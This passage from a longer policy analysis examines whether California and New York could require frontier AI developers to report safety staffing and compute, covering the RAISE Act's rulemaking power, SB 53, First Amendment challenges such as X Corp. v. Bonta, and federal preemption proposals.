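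### A California ballot initiative

A proposed ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026), uses all three types of resource figure, but mainly to decide which companies it covers. It would create a California AI Safety Commission. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2026), which advises the state legislature on budgets and policy, describes the commission as a new independent body with authority to regulate frontier AI companies.

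To be covered, a company would need substantial AI research operations in California, a sufficiently capable AI system, and at least two of these six signs of size:

- a valuation above $10 billion
- more than $1 billion raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year spent on AI research and development
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from AI
- a model trained with more than 10^26 operations
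- more than 500 employees worldwide who work on AI research, development, safety or deployment

These tests measure a company's total effort, so they would not separate safety from the rest. The last one also counts safety staff, so a company with 480 people building and deploying AI could pass the 500-person mark by hiring 30 safety researchers. Casper and colleagues' exemption for safety work aims to prevent this kind of disincentive. Here the disincentive would rarely matter, because a company at the frontier would probably meet two of the other tests anyway.

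Another part of the measure comes closer to regulating safety effort. Companies might have to notify the commission, or get its approval, before a "capability expansion". The commission would have to define that term to include a material reduction of "safety measures, human oversight, or operational constraints" for deployed systems. If a company planned to dismiss most of the people who review its deployed AI agents, the commission could reasonably treat this as a reduction of human oversight. It might then learn of the cut in advance, which it could not do from a monthly report.

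The rule would not cover everyone who works on safety. A company could close a team that studied how to control future models and still not reduce the safety measures on any deployed system. Companies would object that they can't ask for permission every time a reviewer leaves. The commission could respond by setting a threshold, such as a 20% cut in review hours, but companies would then need to keep regular figures on those hours.

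### Moving people as well as computing

Only a few proposals treat safety staff as a resource that policy should influence. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the think tank IFP, suggests how the United States could "pace" AI research that AI systems increasingly do themselves. It recommends identifying the automated research activities likely to pose severe risks and setting a threshold for each. If a developer crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move resources away from the risky activity. Computing and talent could go instead to new applications of existing AI or to research that makes further automation safer.

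This differs from the Becker bill's cap, as Focal News describes it, because it would take effect only after a developer crossed a threshold. It also lets companies send the resources to either safety or customer products, so a developer could move 10 million chip-hours and 50 researchers to customer products without adding anything to safety.

To reward a company for moving resources, the government would have to know where they were before and after the move. It could track computing by comparing two monthly ledgers, but for staff it would need a record from before the threshold was crossed. A company that expected a reward might start assigning people to the risky activity on paper so that it could move them later. Regular headcounts from an earlier period would make this harder. IFP's approach therefore gives a practical reason to start collecting staffing figures before they are needed,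 even if the government never sets a minimum.

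## Could regulators add such a requirement, and would it survive a challenge?

New York's new oversight office could probably make large developers report their safety staffing and computing power without a new law. California would need a new statute because no agency there has that authority. In either state, a rule requiring specific figures would have a reasonable chance of surviving a court challenge, but one requiring developers to say whether they do enough would probably fail. Congress could override both states, but as of December 2026 it has not.

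### New York's rulemaking power

Section 1429 of the RAISE Act gives the office its rulemaking power (codified text in New York State Senate, *Rulemaking authority*, 2026). The section's first sentence lets the office adopt rules "as needed" to implement the act, which would allow it to spell out duties the act already contains. For example, the act requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle internal governance, and a rule could specify that a detailed description includes the number of people who carry out the framework.

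The second sentence goes further and provides that the office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it decides that doing so would help safety and transparency. The section gives three examples: information after a critical safety incident, "sharing plans and protocols", and sending frameworks to the office. The list is explicitly open-ended, and a quarterly report of safety headcount and chip-hours fits the ordinary meaning of "additional reporting".

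A developer could argue that a power to "consider" requirements is not a power to impose them. That argument is weak because an office needs no permission to think about something, and the sentence is in a section titled "Rulemaking authority". Cooley treats the sentence as part of a broad grant of rulemaking power. The developer could also argue that the three examples all concern incidents and safety documents, while staffing is a different kind of subject. That is more plausible, but the words "including but not limited to" count against it.

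New York's courts also limit how broadly an agency can interpret a general mandate. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down a health agency's restrictions on indoor smoking, partly because legislators had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on the same question. A developer could point out that the RAISE Act's first draft included a report of training compute costs, which its sponsors later dropped. But that figure was meant for setting the maximum fine, and no draft included a report on safety resources that legislators could have rejected.

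The office would be safest if it required spending figures only for work on catastrophic risk, the subject of the act. A demand for a company's whole "AI safety" budget would be harder to justify if that budget included work on bias or on protecting children.

The office could also act more narrowly, by asking for staffing figures in the disclosure statement that large developers must file. A company that reported 120 safety staff and then cut the team to 60 would probably have to file again, because the change would be material. But a court might decide that staffing figures don't belong in a statement about a company's identity, owners and contacts. The public also might not see the figures, because the office only has to publish the names of the companies that have filed.

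Any rule will take time. Davis Polk notes that the office must go through notice and comment, publishing a proposal and considering the public's responses before adopting it. The office is also new, and made its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company, will oversee the act's rollout as deputy director.

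Enforcement should be easier. The attorney general can seek penalties when a large developer fails to send a document required "under this article", and that phrase probably covers documents required by the office's rules. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the act on 17 November, a week after the office opened its registration portal.

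A rule requiring a minimum number of safety staff would be harder to defend, because section 1429 mentions reporting and publication but not standards of conduct. Senator Gounardes's bill to have the office set minimum standards for frameworks suggests he thought the office needed clearer instructions. The bill had not moved since it went to committee on 15 May, according to LegiList's *S 10456* (2026).

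### California's agencies can mostly only recommend

SB 53 gives no agency a comparable power. The text in AGORA lets OES adopt regulations only to designate federal incident-reporting rules that developers may follow instead of California's. OES also designs the system for reporting incidents, so it could perhaps add a question about how many people were monitoring the model. But only a developer with an incident to report would see the question, and the act would not clearly require an answer.

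The Department of Technology has a broader view of the subject but less power, because its yearly review of the act's definitions produces only recommendations, which the Legislature can ignore. A new reporting duty would not change any definition, so the review is not the natural place to propose it. The attorney general can enforce the act but cannot add to it.

The act requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes. That might help the state in a dispute about whether a framework describes governance adequately, but it would not give regulatory power to a body that can only make recommendations. California would therefore need a new statute to add such a requirement, such as Senator Becker's bill.

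### When a state can make a company speak

A developer that didn't want to report its safety resources would probably challenge the requirement under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to forbid it. The outcome would depend heavily on which of three tests the court applied:

- **Strict scrutiny** normally applies when a state compels a particular message. The state must have a compelling interest and use narrowly tailored means, and few laws pass.
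- **Intermediate scrutiny** generally applies to commercial speech, which in its simplest form is speech that proposes a sale.
- **The *Zauderer* test** applies to compelled commercial speech that is "purely factual and uncontroversial". It is the most lenient of the three, and the state mainly has to show that the disclosure is reasonably related to a legitimate purpose and not unduly burdensome.

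The last test comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about an Ohio lawyer. He advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Court let Ohio require him to include that fact, since he had little constitutional interest in withholding it.

California relied on this test to defend a 2022 law, AB 587, which required large social media companies to report on their content moderation twice a year. Each company had to tell the attorney general whether and how its terms of service defined six categories of content, including hate speech, extremism and disinformation. It also had to report how many posts it had flagged in each category, what it had done about them and how many people had seen them. X Corp., the owner of the platform formerly called Twitter, sued. A federal district judge applied *Zauderer* and refused to block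 the law.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, reversed that decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta* in September 2024. Judge Milan Smith, writing for the panel, found that the category reports were probably not commercial speech. They were not advertisements, and the companies had no economic motive to write them. Most importantly, they would reveal a company's opinions on politically charged questions, such as whether a post about election fraud is misinformation. California had argued that the law was only a transparency measure, but Smith questioned what it would make transparent.

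Strict scrutiny therefore applied, and California did not argue that the law could pass it. The requirement to report statistics failed along with the requirement to report definitions, because companies had to sort the statistics into the same contested categories. This was a preliminary ruling about who was likely to win, but it binds federal trial courts in California when they consider a similar law.

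### Two ways to write the rule

A rule on safety resources could require a developer to report how many chip-hours it used for each of several defined activities, such as testing whether its models could help someone make a biological weapon. Alternatively, it could require the developer to state whether its safety resources are adequate.

The first version is clearly more factual. An engineer could answer it from the company's logs, and two engineers who disagreed about the dangers of AI should get the same number. This version is also fairly uncontroversial, even though AI safety is contested. The district judge in the X case had quoted an earlier Ninth Circuit ruling that a disclosure can be tied to a controversial issue without being controversial itself, and Smith did not reject that principle.

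The state would have more trouble showing that the report is commercial speech. Like the reports in the X case, it would not be an advertisement, and a developer would have no obvious economic motive to file it. Smith also warned that if every compelled disclosure about a company's activities counted as commercial, a state could make a company reveal its managers' political affiliations and face only a lenient test.

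But the state could reply that reporting chip-hours doesn't require a company to express an opinion, and opinions were the main problem with AB 587. Smith distinguished that law from a Texas one that required "high-level statistics" about moderation without mentioning controversial topics. He also declined to decide whether the neutral parts of AB 587, such as the duty to describe how a company handles user complaints, were constitutional. The ruling therefore leaves open whether a neutral compute-reporting requirement would survive.

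Even under strict scrutiny, California would have a better argument than it had in the X case. Its stated purpose there was to help consumers decide where to get and share news, and preventing a catastrophe is a much weightier interest. The state would still have to show that disclosing spending figures helps prevent one, and a developer would argue that spending does not measure safety.

The second version would be much harder to defend. "Adequate" has no agreed meaning, so a developer would have to decide and announce how much risk it considers acceptable. A company that thinks fears of catastrophe are exaggerated might consider three safety researchers plenty, while another might consider 300 too few. The state would make both take a position in a public argument, much as AB 587 did. The first version would also weaken the state's defense of the second, because strict scrutiny requires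 a state to use a less restrictive alternative if one would work. A developer could reasonably argue that the state should ask for the figures and judge their adequacy itself.

Much would still depend on how regulators defined the categories in the first version:

| What a developer would have to report | Likely difficulty for the state |
|---|---|
| Chip-hours spent testing whether models can help make biological weapons | Low, because the activity is specific and the answer is a number |
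| Chip-hours spent training models to refuse "harmful" requests | Moderate, unless the rule lists the requests, such as instructions for making explosives |
| Chip-hours spent reducing misinformation | High, because this was one of the contested categories in AB 587 |
| Whether safety resources are adequate | Very high, because the answer is an opinion |

An itemized ledger would therefore be more likely to survive a challenge than a single "safety share". To calculate a share, a company has to endorse the state's view of what counts as safety. In a ledger, it can report the hours spent on each activity and let readers decide which activities count. A headcount would raise the same issue, so a rule that counted the people who run particular tests would be easier to defend than one that counted "safety staff".

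A requirement to disclose a compute figure might even be easier to defend than some of what the two states already require. Developers must explain in their frontier AI frameworks how they decide which capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and that involves more judgment than adding up chip-hours.

Two things make the outcome harder to predict. New York is in a different federal circuit, whose judges can consider the X ruling but don't have to follow it. The lenient test also may not last. AEI reports that Justice Clarence Thomas has written that the Supreme Court "should reconsider Zauderer". He is one of nine justices, but if the others agreed, many disclosure laws would be vulnerable, including ones unrelated to AI.

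Either state would probably keep its existing law if it lost such a case, and New York would risk losing only the new rule. Both acts provide that if a court strikes down one part, the rest remains in force.

### Could the federal government override the states?

Federal law can preempt, or override, state law. Congress can do this by passing a statute, and a federal agency sometimes can by using powers Congress has given it. A president cannot preempt a state law by order alone but can direct government lawyers to challenge it in court.

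President Trump's December 2025 executive order called for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws inconsistent with that policy, Spangler reports. It also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that might compel AI developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, so a new reporting rule would be an obvious target. The task force would still have to persuade a judge that the rule violated the Constitution or conflicted with existing federal law.

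The White House also pressed Congress to act. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general could still enforce the federal standards. Roll Call noted that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

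That draft would probably have blocked a state rule on computing power for safety research, because how a company divides its research computing is part of how it develops models. States could still have regulated the use and deployment of AI, so New York might have been able to ask how many people review alerts about customers' misuse of a model, but not how many study ways to make the next model safer.

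In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. This account comes from *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report based on anonymous sources. The negotiators had not published a text.

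By December the leading proposals had moved away from preemption. None of the three main bills on frontier AI would override stronger state laws, and one of them comes from Trahan, who co-wrote the June draft. A state requirement to report safety resources would probably count as stronger, since none of the three bills expressly requires such a report. But none has passed, and Congress could still add preemption to any of them.

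If Congress did preempt SB 53, California would have little to dispute, because by its own terms the act does not apply where federal law preempts it. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. For example, if a Pentagon contract required a developer to keep its computing use secret, a reporting duty added to SB 53 might not apply to that work.

### One national rule or several state rules?

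A White House official told Spangler that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation" and that the most restrictive states should not dictate national policy. The second point has some merit. A developer can't easily run one safety program for Californians and another for everyone else, so a California rule can affect people across the country who can't vote there.

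The patchwork argument is weak against the current laws, which share most of their wording, but stronger against a requirement to report safety resources. If five states each defined safety work differently, a company might have to publish five different figures for the same work, and readers would learn less than from a single figure. A national rule would also let people compare companies wherever they are based.

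Supporters of state action answer that Congress may not provide a national rule. Brad Carson, a former congressman who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that states had acted as a backstop on technology for two decades while Congress stalled, and that the June draft would turn the current minimum into a federal maximum. He called preemption a "generational mistake", and Governor Hochul called Trump's approach an "abdication of responsibility of epic proportions".

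States can also test a rule before the whole country adopts it. If New York required developers to report chip-hours by category and the figures turned out to be useless, it could drop the requirement after a year or two, and other states would know not to copy it.

A single national definition of safety spending would be better than several state ones, but preemption without a federal reporting duty would be worse than either because it would stop New York from collecting the figures. Congress could avoid this by writing the categories itself and letting state attorneys general enforce them, much as Trahan's office described the June draft's approach to frameworks. Until then, California and New York could avoid most of the patchwork problem by agreeing on one set of categories, as they already have for most of their existing laws.
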